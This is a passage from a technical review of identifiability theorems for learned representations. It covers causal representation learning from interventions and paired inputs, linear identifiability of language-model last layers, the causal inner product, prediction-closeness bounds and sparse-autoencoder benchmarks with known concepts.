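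The requirements grow when neither the mixing function nor the causal relations have a known form. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that one perfect intervention per factor is generally enough for two factors, but its proof for larger numbers uses two different perfect interventions on each factor, or 20 interventional datasets for ten factors. The researcher must also know which datasets share a target. Ng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing*, prove that when each intervention targets a single factor, this knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets themselves, apart from their names. Recovering only the causal graph can take fewer interventions. Jiang and Aragam (2023), in *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions*,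 need at most one per hidden variable and do not assume that the number of hidden variables is known.

Ng and colleagues try to make the environments more realistic by allowing interventions to be soft, to affect several factors at once and to have unknown targets. They assume that each factor is a function of its causes plus Gaussian noise, and they recover the whole causal graph. Each factor remains mixed with its "surrounding parents", the direct causes that also directly cause all of its effects. In the two-factor example, we can therefore recover z₂ by itself but z₁ only in combination with z₂. The theorem also requires many environments. For ten factors with 15 direct dependencies, the first of its two variability conditions alone requires 36.

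Such data exist in genetics, where experimenters can switch off one gene at a time, although Ng and colleagues point out that many of these interventions are soft. An image renderer also allows interventions, because its user controls the factors. Ordinary text has no obvious equivalent. One could ask writers, or a language model, to write only in the past tense, but this would probably also change the topics and style, making it an intervention on several factors.

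### Pairs in which few concepts change

A pair of inputs can provide information about concepts even if nobody knows which concepts differ between them. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Three concepts change, while the shape and the object stay the same.

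Their theorem assumes that activations are linear in the concepts, h = Az, so that the columns of A are the writing directions. Concepts that don't change within a pair cancel, so the difference between the pair's two activations is a weighted sum of the writing directions of the concepts that changed. The network may therefore represent far more concepts than it has dimensions, as long as the concepts that change in at least one pair have linearly independent writing directions.

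A sparse shift autoencoder uses one affine map to encode each difference as a few numbers and another to reconstruct the difference from them. If the differences span all the varying concepts, perfect reconstruction determines the concept changes up to an invertible linear map. To remove this ambiguity, the theorem requires the encodings to have, on average, no more non-zero coordinates than the average number of concepts that change.

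The running example, h = s·a + t·b, shows why this works if s and t can take continuous values. Suppose half of the pairs change only s and the other half only t. The change within each pair then has one non-zero entry in coordinates for s and t, but two in coordinates for s + t and s − t, because changing either concept changes both the sum and the difference. Joshi and colleagues adapt an argument by Lachapelle and colleagues to show that, under their conditions, every linear mixture other than reordering and rescaling increases the average number of non-zero entries. The columns of the decoder must therefore be the writing directions a and b, up to order, sign and length.

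The main condition is that, for each varying concept, every other varying concept must change in at least one of the pairs where the first stays fixed. With ten concepts, this can hold even if nine change in every pair, as long as each concept is sometimes the one that stays fixed. The concepts may also be correlated.

If the condition fails, the result depends on how the concepts change together. Suppose s sometimes changes alone, but t never changes without s. The pairs still determine a, but they determine b only up to adding a multiple of a, so a steering vector for t might also change s. If both concepts change in every pair, but by unrelated amounts, the pairs determine the plane that contains a and b but not the two directions within it. If both always change by equal amounts, the pairs determine only a + b.

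The theorem also requires the changes to have a continuous distribution. This is a serious restriction for text, where concepts such as tense or grammatical number are closer to binary than to continuous. Let s and t be binary again, with values +1 and −1. When a pair flips both, only one of s + t and s − t changes, so a change in two real concepts looks like a change in one false concept. If each pair flips one or both concepts, and more than half flip both, the false concepts give the sparser description.

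Pairs are easy to obtain. Joshi and colleagues suggest sampling two prompts at random from a dataset, and consecutive video frames are a natural source for images. The theorem assumes linearity, so a successful fit cannot by itself establish that the linear representation hypothesis is true. Practice also departs from the theorem. Training limits the sum of the entries' absolute values instead of the number of non-zero entries, which is not differentiable, and the autoencoder has more coordinates than there are varying concepts, since nobody knows how many concepts vary.

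### Sparse dependence

The same counting argument works if the links between variables are sparse. If a robot pushes one of two balls, the push affects one factor when the factors are the balls' positions, but two when they are the sum and difference of those positions. Lachapelle and colleagues developed this idea, called mechanism sparsity, in 2022 for data in which actions affect few factors and each factor depends on few past factors. Entangled factors need more links, so a penalty on links favors the original factors. As with pairs, the argument fails for factors whose links are too similar.

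Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, study the links from factors to observed variables. In an image where some pixels show a cup, others show a plate, and one lamp lights both, the shape of the cup affects only the first group of pixels, the shape of the plate only the second, and the brightness of the lamp both. Their theorem separates these three kinds of factor from one another, and it requires neither labels nor independent factors. The colour and shape of the cup may remain mixed, because they affect the same pixels. The theorem separates every factor if the pattern of links is diverse enough.

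Their definition counts a link if a factor affects a variable at any of its values. A cup that can appear anywhere in the image has links to every pixel, so the structure is no longer sparse. Activations have a similar problem, because a concept's writing direction can have non-zero entries for most neurons in a layer.

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025) assume sparse connections between levels of concepts. For example, "bicycle" depends on a few parts, such as wheels and a frame, and these depend on finer details. They prove that one can recover each visual concept up to an invertible function if this hierarchy is sparse enough and some further conditions hold, and they use the result to extract concepts from text-to-image models. They justify their approach by causal minimality, the principle that the simplest causal model that explains the data is the true one.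 This principle is reasonable, but one cannot confirm it from the data.

Ordinary sparse autoencoders rely on another kind of sparsity, in which each activation contains only a few active features. Classical dictionary learning theorems guarantee recovery in such cases, but Joshi and colleagues note that these theorems require the features' directions to be nearly uncorrelated. Related concepts such as truthfulness and harmlessness may not meet this condition. Joshi and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by O'Neill and colleagues that the simple encoders in sparse autoencoders cannot compute the best sparse code, even when the correct directions are recoverable.

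### Restricted mixing functions

Linear ICA succeeds without extra data because it restricts the mixing function. A weaker restriction is that the mixing function roughly preserves distances. Nelson and colleagues assume that small steps in the factors and the corresponding steps in the data differ in length by a factor of at most 1 + δ in either direction. They also assume independent, non-Gaussian factors and an autoencoder that reconstructs the data perfectly, with a decoder that also roughly preserves distances.

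If both the true mixing function and the learned decoder preserve distances, so does the map τ from true to learned factors. A map that preserves distances exactly is a rotation or reflection combined with a shift, and a map that nearly preserves them is close to such a map. This excludes the entangling map of Locatello and colleagues, which stretches some distances and shrinks others. Linear ICA can then remove the rotation because the factors are not Gaussian. This recovers the factors approximately, up to order and sign, and the error shrinks as distances are better preserved.

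Nelson and colleagues use a white square on a black background to show when images might satisfy the assumption. Moving the square slightly to the right turns a strip of pixels white at its right edge and a strip black at its left edge. These strips have the same area wherever the square is, so equal steps in position cause equal changes in the image. If the square's size also varies, each step changes more pixels when the square is larger, but the distortion stays bounded over a limited range of sizes and positions. The assumption seems less natural for text, where adding the single word "not" may reverse the meaning and a long paraphrase may preserve it.

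To test the recipe, they trained plain autoencoders on four image datasets and applied linear ICA to the learned coordinates. The table shows modularity, the degree to which each learned coordinate encodes only one true factor, with 1 being a perfect score. The three methods in the middle rows add penalties that encourage disentanglement.

| Method | Average | Shapes3D | MPI3D | Falcor3D | Isaac3D |
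|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| β-VAE | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| β-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| BioAE | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| Plain autoencoder with ICA | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

The improvement from 0.39 to 0.65 suggests that the plain autoencoder had already learned the factors in roughly linear form, and that a large part of the remaining problem was choosing the axes. But ICA hardly helped on MPI3D, the only one of the four datasets with photographs of a real scene. ICA also did worse than β-VAE and β-TCVAE on compactness, which measures whether each factor occupies only one coordinate. The researchers used the true factors to select the best settings, so these are best-case scores that a user without labels should not expect to match.

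A second experiment used a large network for microscope images of cells. Nelson and colleagues trained classifiers to detect whether an experimenter had disrupted a certain gene, and tested them on plates of cells left out of training. Across six genes, ICA raised the average score (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) by 0.004 to 0.025 over whitening alone, which removes correlations between coordinates. A random rotation after whitening lowered the score for five of the six genes. Since the classifiers used one coordinate at a time, this is evidence that the axes found by ICA were more useful than arbitrary ones. It is only indirect evidence that the axes match biological factors, because nobody knows the true factors behind these images.

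### Recovering only some concepts

Most users of probes and steering vectors need only a few concepts, not every factor behind the data. *Learning Interpretable Concepts* (2024), by Rajendran and colleagues, aims to recover just those concepts. It identifies each value of a concept with an affine subspace of the space of factors, a flat set that need not contain the origin. In the running example, the value s = 1 corresponds to the line of all points (1, t). The data consist of several datasets, each collected under a condition on some concept. According to Joshi and colleagues, the theorem recovers the subspaces for these concepts up to a linear transformation. The remaining factors can stay entangled.

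*Concept Modulation Models* (Yi, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes more generally what a limited set of conditions can determine. It centers on the log ratio between the densities of the factors under two conditions. If two models fit the data in every observed condition, the map τ between their factors must preserve all of these ratios. This one requirement covers the auxiliary-variable and interventional proofs above, which differ mainly in how they show that few maps satisfy it.

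In the main example, a condition a changes the density of the factors to p(z | a) ∝ q(z)·exp(f(a)·z), where f(a) is an unknown vector. The log ratio between conditions a and a₀ is (f(a) − f(a₀))·z plus a constant, so it depends on a single weighted sum of the factors. The data determine, up to an affine map, the part of z in the subspace spanned by the differences f(a) − f(a₀), while the rest could be arbitrarily distorted. If the differences span the whole space, the data determine all the factors up to an affine map.

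To apply this to probes, suppose the two conditions are positive and negative reviews. An ideal classifier for the two groups computes the log ratio, up to a constant. Every model that fits the data must give the same log ratio, even if the models differ on all other factors. If the label affects only sentiment, the ratio measures sentiment. If positive reviews are also shorter, it measures a mixture of sentiment and length, and separating them would require a second contrast. In both cases, the ratio doesn't determine a writing direction, because that depends on which other factors we hold fixed.

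Yi and colleagues also ask when the observed conditions determine the data under an unobserved one. Suppose we have neutral text, formal text and French text, and want to predict formal French text. We can do this if the log ratio for the combination is the sum of the two separate log ratios. The sum is correct for interventions that change different factors and leave the mechanisms of all other factors unchanged. If formality works differently in French, the sum is wrong, and two models that match on all three observed conditions can differ on the fourth.

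Even the strongest of these theorems does not establish which recovered factor corresponds to which concept. Identifying the coordinate for sentiment, for example, still requires labels, though not necessarily many. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (2025) starts with factors that causal representation learning has already recovered, then estimates which coordinate matches each concept and the function that connects them. Its linear version has a guarantee for a finite number of labelled examples, but its nonlinear version has one only as the number of examples approaches infinity.

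## Theorems about what trained predictors must share

The methods in the previous section train a network to recover factors, but most networks that people probe and steer learn to predict. A language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an image classifier predicts a label. If two models make exactly the same predictions, their last layers can differ only in limited ways, even though predicting well does not obviously require any particular representation.

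### From equal predictions to a matrix

A language model turns the text so far, x, into a final activation f(x). It also stores one vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary. (In earlier sections, g was the mixing function.) A token's score is the dot product f(x)·g(y), and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

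*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) analyses all models of this form, including GPT-2, GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers. Suppose a second model, with functions f′ and g′, has the same number of dimensions d and gives every token the same probability as the first model does after every text.

1. Take two tokens A and B. The ratio p(A | x)/p(B | x) is the same in both models, and the sum in the denominator cancels from it.
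2. Take logarithms. This gives (g(A) − g(B))·f(x) = (g′(A) − g′(B))·f′(x) for every x.
3. Choose d pairs of tokens, and make their difference vectors the columns of a matrix L for the first model and L′ for the second. The d equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x).
4. If both matrices are invertible, then f′(x) = M·f(x), where M = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ is the same for every x.

If the activations span the whole space, substituting this result into Step 2 shows that differences between token vectors are multiplied by the inverse transpose, M⁻ᵀ. The token vectors are determined only up to a common shift, because adding the same vector to all of them changes no probability. The argument assumes nothing about the network that computes f, so the two models may have different architectures and depths.

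Step 4 requires the vocabulary to contain d pairs of tokens whose differences point in d independent directions. Roeder and colleagues call this the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has more than enough, with about 50,000 tokens and roughly a thousand dimensions. An image classifier with 1,000 labels and 2,048 dimensions cannot satisfy the condition.

If every optimal training run reproduces the data distribution exactly, all runs make the same predictions, and the last layer is statistically identifiable up to an invertible linear map. The theorem does not involve any underlying factors, so it does not establish structural identifiability.

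The running example, h = s·a + t·b, can serve as the last layer of a model with four tokens. Let s be +1 if the next word should be masculine and −1 if it should be feminine, and let t be +1 for English and −1 for French. The token vectors are (1, 0.5) for "king", (−1, 2) for "queen", (1, −2) for "roi" and (−1, −0.5) for "reine". For an English text whose next word should be masculine, the activation is (1.6, 0.8). The token scores are then 2, 0, 0 and −2, so "king" has a probability of 78%.

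A second model has the activation (s, t) and the token vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). It gives the same scores for this text and for the other three kinds. For the pairs roi–reine and queen–reine, the difference vectors are (2, −1.5) and (0, 2.5) in the first model, and (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the second. Step 4 then gives

M = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]].

### What the matrix does to directions

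Writing directions change by M, like the activations themselves, and reading directions change by M⁻ᵀ, like the token vectors.

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Writing direction of s | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Writing direction of t | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1) |
| Reading direction of s | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| Reading direction of t | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1) |
| Angle between the two writing directions | 53° | 90° |
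| Angle between reading and writing s | 37° | 0° |

So M turns a and b into perpendicular axes without changing any prediction. The model's predictions therefore don't determine whether two concepts have perpendicular directions. But if a concept occupies a plane in one model, it also occupies a plane in the other, namely the image of the first plane under M. Parallel displacements stay parallel, and if a linear probe can read a concept in one model, another linear probe can read it equally well in the other.

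Yao and colleagues proved that no rule can convert reading directions into writing directions consistently under all invertible maps, and the second model shows why. Every invertible matrix with first row (1, 0) leaves the reading direction (1, 0) unchanged, so a consistent rule would have to return a writing direction that all of these matrices also leave unchanged, and the only such vector is zero.

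Some common procedures depend on angles even when their results don't appear to. Yao and colleagues point out that a difference in means changes correctly under any M, but principal component analysis does not, because it ranks directions by variance and so needs a measure of length. Fitting a probe with the usual penalty on the squared length of its weights also needs one, so two researchers who fit such probes to equivalent models can get directions that M does not map to each other. Erasure by orthogonal projection also depends on angles.

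This freedom also exists in attention layers, where the model compares query vectors with key vectors through dot products. Multiplying all queries by an invertible matrix and all keys by its inverse transpose leaves every dot product unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that angles among query vectors, or among key vectors, are not properties of the model's function. The change does not affect the residual stream, the activation that each layer reads from and adds to, so it is no reason to reject angles measured there.

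### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) proposed the causal inner product for language models, under which two concepts are orthogonal if they can vary independently, as gender and language can. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* restates their definitions for binary concepts. A concept has a direction among the token vectors if changing only that concept, as from "king" to "queen", always shifts the token vector by a positive multiple of one fixed vector. It has a direction among the activations if changing only that concept in the text always shifts the activation by a positive multiple of one fixed vector. In this report's terms, the token direction is used to read the concept from the activation, and the activation direction to write it.

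Their concrete choice uses the covariance matrix C of the token vectors, counting every token in the vocabulary once. The inner product of two token directions u and v is uᵀC⁻¹v, and multiplying a reading direction by C⁻¹ gives the matching writing direction. With the four tokens of the first model,

C⁻¹ = [[1.36, 0.48], [0.48, 0.64]],

which takes the reading direction (1, −0.75) to (1, 0), the writing direction a. This happens to be the same matrix as the covariance of the activations, which the Haufe transformation used for the same conversion, although here it comes only from the tokens.

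*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method as a change of coordinates. The method subtracts a constant vector from the token vectors and multiplies the results by an invertible matrix. It multiplies the activations by the inverse transpose of that matrix. Ordinary dot products and angles then have the intended meaning. In the example, this change turns the first model into the second, up to a rotation.

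The method is consistent with the impossibility proof because it uses more information than the reading direction alone. Transforming the model by M also changes C, so the formula returns M times the old writing direction. The angles are therefore the same in all equivalent models. This does not make them correct, because weighting tokens by frequency would give a different covariance matrix, and the angles computed from it would also be the same in all equivalent models.

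The conversion is correct in the example because masculine and feminine tokens are equally common in both languages. If we remove "reine", the remaining three tokens still satisfy the diversity condition, but the formula returns 1.5a + 0.75b for s. Steering along this vector would make the text more English as well as more masculine. The method therefore relies on concepts that can vary freely also being uncorrelated across the vocabulary. A real vocabulary may have gaps like the missing "reine".

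### Without diverse tokens

Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different numbers of dimensions. Let F be the space that the activations span and G the space that differences between token vectors span. An activation affects a token's score only through its part in the projection of G onto F, and a token difference only through its part in the projection of F onto G. The two projections have the same dimension, which Marconato and colleagues call the effective complexity of the model.

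They prove that two models make the same predictions exactly when these effective parts correspond through suitable invertible linear maps. The rest of the activation is arbitrary. For example, we can extend the second model's activation from (s, t) to (s, t, st) and give every token a third coordinate of zero without changing any prediction. A linear probe can then read whether s and t have the same sign, which no linear probe can read from (s, t). A successful probe can therefore depend on a part of the activation that doesn't affect the output.

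Marconato and colleagues then ask which linear properties all equivalent models share. In their main example, a model reads a passage and then a question about it, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model is relationally linear for this question if the part of its activation after the question that matters for the answer is an affine function of its activation after the passage alone. A linear probe on the earlier activation can then predict the probabilities the model would assign to "yes" and "no" if asked. The concept here is the model's own answer, which may differ from a human label.

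If the directions involved lie in the effective parts, this property and the version of linear probing that follows from it each hold in all equivalent models or in none. Diverse tokens guarantee that this extra condition is met. The theorem explains why a linear property found in one model should appear in another with the same predictions, but not why the first model had it.

Models that make the same predictions can differ in whether their token differences are parallel. In the example, king minus queen equals roi minus reine. Marconato and colleagues show that two such differences are parallel within the effective part exactly when their log probability ratios are proportional across all texts, so predictions determine whether they are parallel there. Predictions don't constrain the differences outside the effective part. Suppose the second model's activations have a third coordinate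 that is always zero. We can set the third coordinate of the token vectors to 5 for "roi", −5 for "reine" and 0 for the English tokens without affecting any score. The differences are then (2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 10), which are about 79 degrees apart.

Real models do not seem to have the large distortions that the theorem allows outside the effective part. Such distortions would dominate the first principal components, yet researchers often see parallel differences in plots of those components. Marconato and colleagues suggest that the diversity condition may happen to hold in these models, or that the architecture and training algorithm favor solutions with small distortions. In the second case, the linear structure comes partly from causes that the theorem does not cover.

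Marconato and colleagues' conclusions about trained models also assume that each model represents the data distribution exactly. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, but some sequences may never occur in real text, so an exact match may be impossible for a model of any size. Their proof also requires the models to share a vocabulary, although they expect a similar result for the tokens that two vocabularies have in common.

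### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. Whether nearly equal predictions imply a nearly linear relation between the models' activations depends on how one measures the difference in predictions. The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the two models' probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that the KL divergence can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map comes close to relating the activations.

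The construction is easiest to picture in two dimensions. In the first model, the token vectors lie on a circle of radius ρ, and each input's activation is closest in angle to the token that should follow it. In the second model, the tokens are shuffled around the circle and the activations move with them. As ρ grows, both models become almost certain of the same token for every input, so their predictions converge. But the activations don't change as ρ grows, and for a suitable shuffle, no linear map takes the first model's activations to the second's.

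Nielsen and colleagues simulated such a pair. The table gives the mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations, which is 1 if an invertible linear map relates them exactly.

| Length ρ of token vectors | KL divergence | Mean canonical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The equations in Roeder and colleagues' proof use log ratios between token probabilities, including those of very unlikely tokens, and this is where the guarantee is lost. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the KL divergence but changes the token's log ratio to other tokens by 6.9. In a language model, only a few tokens are plausible after most texts, so most of the log ratios have little influence on the training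 loss.

Something similar can happen in training. Nielsen and colleagues trained image classifiers with two-dimensional activations on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The activations for trucks lay between those for automobiles and ships in one run, and between those for automobiles and horses in another. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between the two models' activations was only 0.55. Nearly equal performance therefore does not guarantee similar representations. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, which is not small, so the pair does not illustrate the theorem exactly. Two dimensions also force the ten classes into a ring, where the order of neighbours matters more than it would in a large model.

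Other measures do give a guarantee. For example, the 2025 paper defines a distance based on the variance of differences in log probabilities. If this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity of the activations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions and the maximum dissimilarity is 1. With 1,000 dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.0005.

In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) use a simpler measure, the root mean squared difference between the two models' scores after centering the scores for each input. If this logit distance is D, the mean canonical correlation is at least 1 − D²/(dμ), where μ is the d-th largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the first model's scores. So the guarantee is weak if some dimension of the activation hardly affects the scores. They also prove that a concept linearly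 readable in one model is approximately readable in the other, with an error proportional to D².

A small KL divergence does limit the logit distance D if no probability falls below some τ > 0. The bound is D² ≤ 4(log τ)²/τ times the KL divergence. With 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the factor is at least about 23 million. Even with a KL divergence of 0.001, the bound on D² would be about 23,000, which is too loose to be useful in practice. Nielsen and colleagues show that the dependence on τ cannot be improved, apart from logarithmic terms.

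The difference matters for distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. The 2026 paper compared students trained to minimise the KL divergence with students trained to match the teacher's scores. On a synthetic task, both kinds classified 99.9% of inputs correctly, but the mean canonical correlation with the teacher was 0.58 for the KL students and 0.999 for the score-matching students. On generated images of birds, the teacher had learned to represent both the class and attributes such as crest color. The KL students classified the birds at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on them identified the attribute barely more often than the 3% or so expected by chance. For students trained on the absolute differences between scores, probe accuracy was 17 percentage points below the teacher's.

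These models are small, with 2- and 10-dimensional activations. On both tasks, the students trained on scores also reached a lower KL divergence than those trained on KL divergence, so the comparison does not hold KL divergence fixed. Still, a student can inherit a teacher's classifications without its concept directions.

### Layers before the last

Most probing and steering is done in middle layers. The rest of the network computes the output from these layers nonlinearly, so the proof of Roeder and colleagues does not apply there, because Step 2 needs a dot product. Nelson and colleagues split the network into an encoder up to the chosen layer and a decoder after it. They assume that all optimal training runs produce the same outputs, and that each decoder stretches or shrinks small distances by a factor of at most 1 + L.

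Under these assumptions, the activations of any two optimal runs agree up to a rigid motion (a rotation or reflection combined with a shift), with an error of at most

ε = c·√(2L + L²)·Δ,

where c and Δ are constants that do not depend on the model or on L. The square root is 0.14 at L = 0.01, 0.46 at L = 0.1 and 1.73 at L = 1. Because it behaves like √(2L) for small L, halving the error requires reducing L to about a quarter.

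Unlike the linear guarantee, this one also covers angles, because a rigid motion preserves them. If L is small, the angle between two concept directions is nearly the same in every optimal run. The assumption excludes maps such as M, which lengthens some vectors by 58%. If one decoder preserves distances exactly and another must undo M first, the second has L = 0.58.

Ordinary networks probably do not satisfy the assumption. If a decoder ignores some direction, it maps different activations to the same output, so no finite L is large enough. A classifier does this whenever it discards a detail irrelevant to the label. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is hard to test. They note that several popular regularisation techniques push networks towards preserving distances, but this does not establish how small L is in a given model.

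Linear ICA can provably remove most of the remaining freedom. If two runs agree up to a linear map with error ε, whitening followed by ICA makes them agree up to the order and signs of the coordinates, with an error of at most Kε + K′ε². The constants K and K′ depend on the covariance of the activations and on the measure of non-Gaussianity that ICA uses. The theorem also applies to the last layer of a language model, but how well retrained models agree in practice has to be measured.

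### From shared activations to human concepts

A theorem that connects predictors with concepts must assume something about how concepts produce text. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a set of discrete concepts c generates both the context x and the next token y. The concepts may cause one another in any way, but once they are fixed, the context gives no further information about the next token. So if a name appears early in a story and returns later, the name itself must count as a concept.

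The derivation begins with Bayes' rule, p(y | x) = p(y | c)·p(c | x)/p(c | x, y), which holds for every combination of concept values c.

1. Take logarithms and average over the combinations, weighting each by p(c | y). The log probability of y becomes a weighted sum of the terms log p(c | x), plus a term that does not depend on x, minus an error term.
2. Subtract the result for one token from the result for another, and replace the left side by a difference of scores.
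3. Collect d such equations and invert the matrix of token differences, as Roeder and colleagues do.

The result is f(x) ≈ A·[log p(c | x)] + b, where the vector in brackets has one entry for every combination c of concept values. The final activation f(x) is therefore approximately a linear function of the log probabilities of those combinations given the context x.

There may be very many combinations. Twenty binary concepts have 1,048,576, far more than a language model has dimensions, so A has no inverse and the activation need not determine all the log probabilities. The formula becomes simpler if the concepts are binary and independent of one another given the context. The columns of A for a concept's two values then cancel in such a way that

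f(x) ≈ Σ aₖ·log(pₖ/(1 − pₖ)) + b,

where pₖ is the probability that concept k is present. Each concept then has one writing direction aₖ, and the contributions add. But the activation moves with the log odds of the concept, not with its value. Raising pₖ from 50% to 90% moves the activation by 2.2aₖ, and raising it from 90% to 99% moves it by another 2.4aₖ. If the concepts are not independent given the context, interaction terms can remain.

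The approximation also requires that the context and next token together almost determine the concepts. The theorem applies in the limit where ε, the total probability of all combinations of concepts other than the most likely one, approaches zero. In this limit, the distribution of concepts given a token must become nearly the same for all the tokens used in the proof. Liu and colleagues argue that this is plausible because a single token depends on only a few concepts. But "merci" is strong evidence that a text is French, and "thanks" that it is English, so the proof could not use both. It needs d + 1 suitable tokens that are also diverse. A third condition limits how much the choice of token can change the log probabilities of the concepts in a given context.

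*Complete or Sparse* (Zhou and Klindt, 2026) makes different assumptions, about classification in general rather than text specifically. The factors z are continuous, and an invertible function of them produces the input, so the input determines every factor. The label probabilities are a softmax of W·z for some matrix W. After centering, W has rank r, which is the number of independent combinations of factors that affect the labels.

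If the activation has at least r dimensions, every optimal network computes Az plus a remainder that its last layer discards. The remainder can be any function of the factors, such as the third coordinate st above. If the activation has fewer than r dimensions, the best encoder is generally nonlinear in the factors. Zhou and Klindt prove this by contradiction.

1. Suppose a linear encoder Az were optimal. With too few dimensions, A maps some line of factor values to zero. The predictions stay uniform along this line, while the true probabilities change.
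2. If the encoder is optimal, no small change to the activation at any point on the line can improve the prediction there. This condition requires a weighted sum of exponentials to vanish along the whole line.
3. Exponentials with different rates are linearly independent, so every weight must be zero. The vectors for all labels are then equal, and the model predicts a uniform distribution for every input.
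4. A slightly different linear encoder already does better than that, so the original one was not optimal.

In a simulation with r = 8, a nonlinear encoder fitted the labels better than a linear one at 2, 4 and 6 dimensions. At 8 and 10 dimensions, both fitted them almost perfectly. Nobody knows which case applies to language, because the rank of the true next-token distribution is unknown. If that rank exceeds the model's number of dimensions, the model cannot match the distribution exactly, so guarantees for optimal models that depend on an exact match do not apply.

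A separate problem arises if there are more than r factors. The labels then depend on a compressed version of the factors, and the activation can still be linear in z without determining every factor. Zhou and Klindt show that the factors can still be recovered if they are sparse enough. If at most k factors are non-zero at once, and A maps no non-zero vector with 2k or fewer non-zero entries to zero, then only one z with at most k non-zero entries fits each activation. In simulations with n factors, a sparse decoder that was given A recovered the factors almost perfectly, whereas a linear decoder explained only about r/n of the variance. A dictionary learning method that estimated the directions from the activations reached a correlation of about 0.86 with the true factors when one factor was active at a time, and did worse when more were active.

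Zhou and Klindt's theorem derives linear activations by assuming that the log probabilities of the labels are already linear in the factors, apart from a normalising term. It recovers whichever variables satisfy this assumption. The theorem doesn't guarantee a direction for a human concept that is a nonlinear function of those variables, such as the product of two of them, even in a network with ample dimensions.

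## Experiments on models with known concepts

The theorems above give conditions for recovering concepts, but nobody can check most of these conditions in a trained language model. Researchers could instead test whether a method finds the right concepts, but for an ordinary language model they don't know what the right concepts are. If no feature of a sparse autoencoder matches "past tense", the autoencoder may have failed, or the model may represent tense in some other way. To tell these explanations apart, researchers build known concepts into the activations or the text.

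In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built known concepts into artificial activations. They chose 16,384 directions in a 768-dimensional space, one for each feature, and made each activation by adding up the directions of the active features, about 34 on average. Some features tend to occur together, and some occur only when a more general one does, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The linear representation hypothesis is true of these data by construction, so a method that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model. None of the five autoencoder designs they trained recovered the features perfectly. The design whose features best matched the true directions reconstructed the activations poorly, and another design improved its reconstruction without learning the true features.

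*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more extreme case, also with artificial activations. Three of four autoencoder designs explained 67 to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. The fourth recovered nearly all of them in one setting. In a real model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the variance explained.

### Three scores

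Suppose a method turns each input into m learned coordinates, together called a code, and we know the values of d concepts for n inputs. Three scores compare the code with the concepts.

The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures whether each concept has a coordinate of its own.

1. Compute the correlation between every coordinate and every concept, and ignore its sign.
2. Pair each concept with a different coordinate so that the sum of the paired correlations is as large as possible.
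3. Average the paired correlations.

The result is 1 if the code matches the concepts up to permutation and rescaling. A variant that correlates ranks instead of values also gives 1 if each coordinate is an increasing nonlinear function of its concept.

R-squared (R²) measures whether the code contains the concepts. We fit a regression that predicts each concept from all the coordinates, and compute the share of the concept's variance that the regression explains on new inputs. With a linear regression, R² is 1 whenever the concepts are an affine function of the code, so it cannot distinguish a disentangled code from an entangled one.

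DCI stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. We train a classifier or regression to predict each concept from the code and record how important coordinate i is for concept j. Let pᵢ be the shares of coordinate i's importance that go to each concept, and let H be the entropy, which is 0 if one share is 1 and log d if all shares are equal. The disentanglement of coordinate i is

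Dᵢ = 1 − H(pᵢ)/log d.

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one concept and 0 if it matters equally for all. The overall score weights each coordinate by its share of the total importance. Completeness swaps the roles of coordinates and concepts, so it is 1 if each concept depends on a single coordinate. Informativeness is how accurately the concepts can be predicted from the coordinates. An extended version adds explicitness, which is high if very simple classifiers are enough to make these predictions.

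The running example, h = s·a + t·b, shows how much the scores can differ. The coordinates of h are s + 0.6t and 0.8t. For DCI, we can scale each coordinate to variance 1, use the absolute regression weights as importances, and normalize the importances for each concept to sum to 1.

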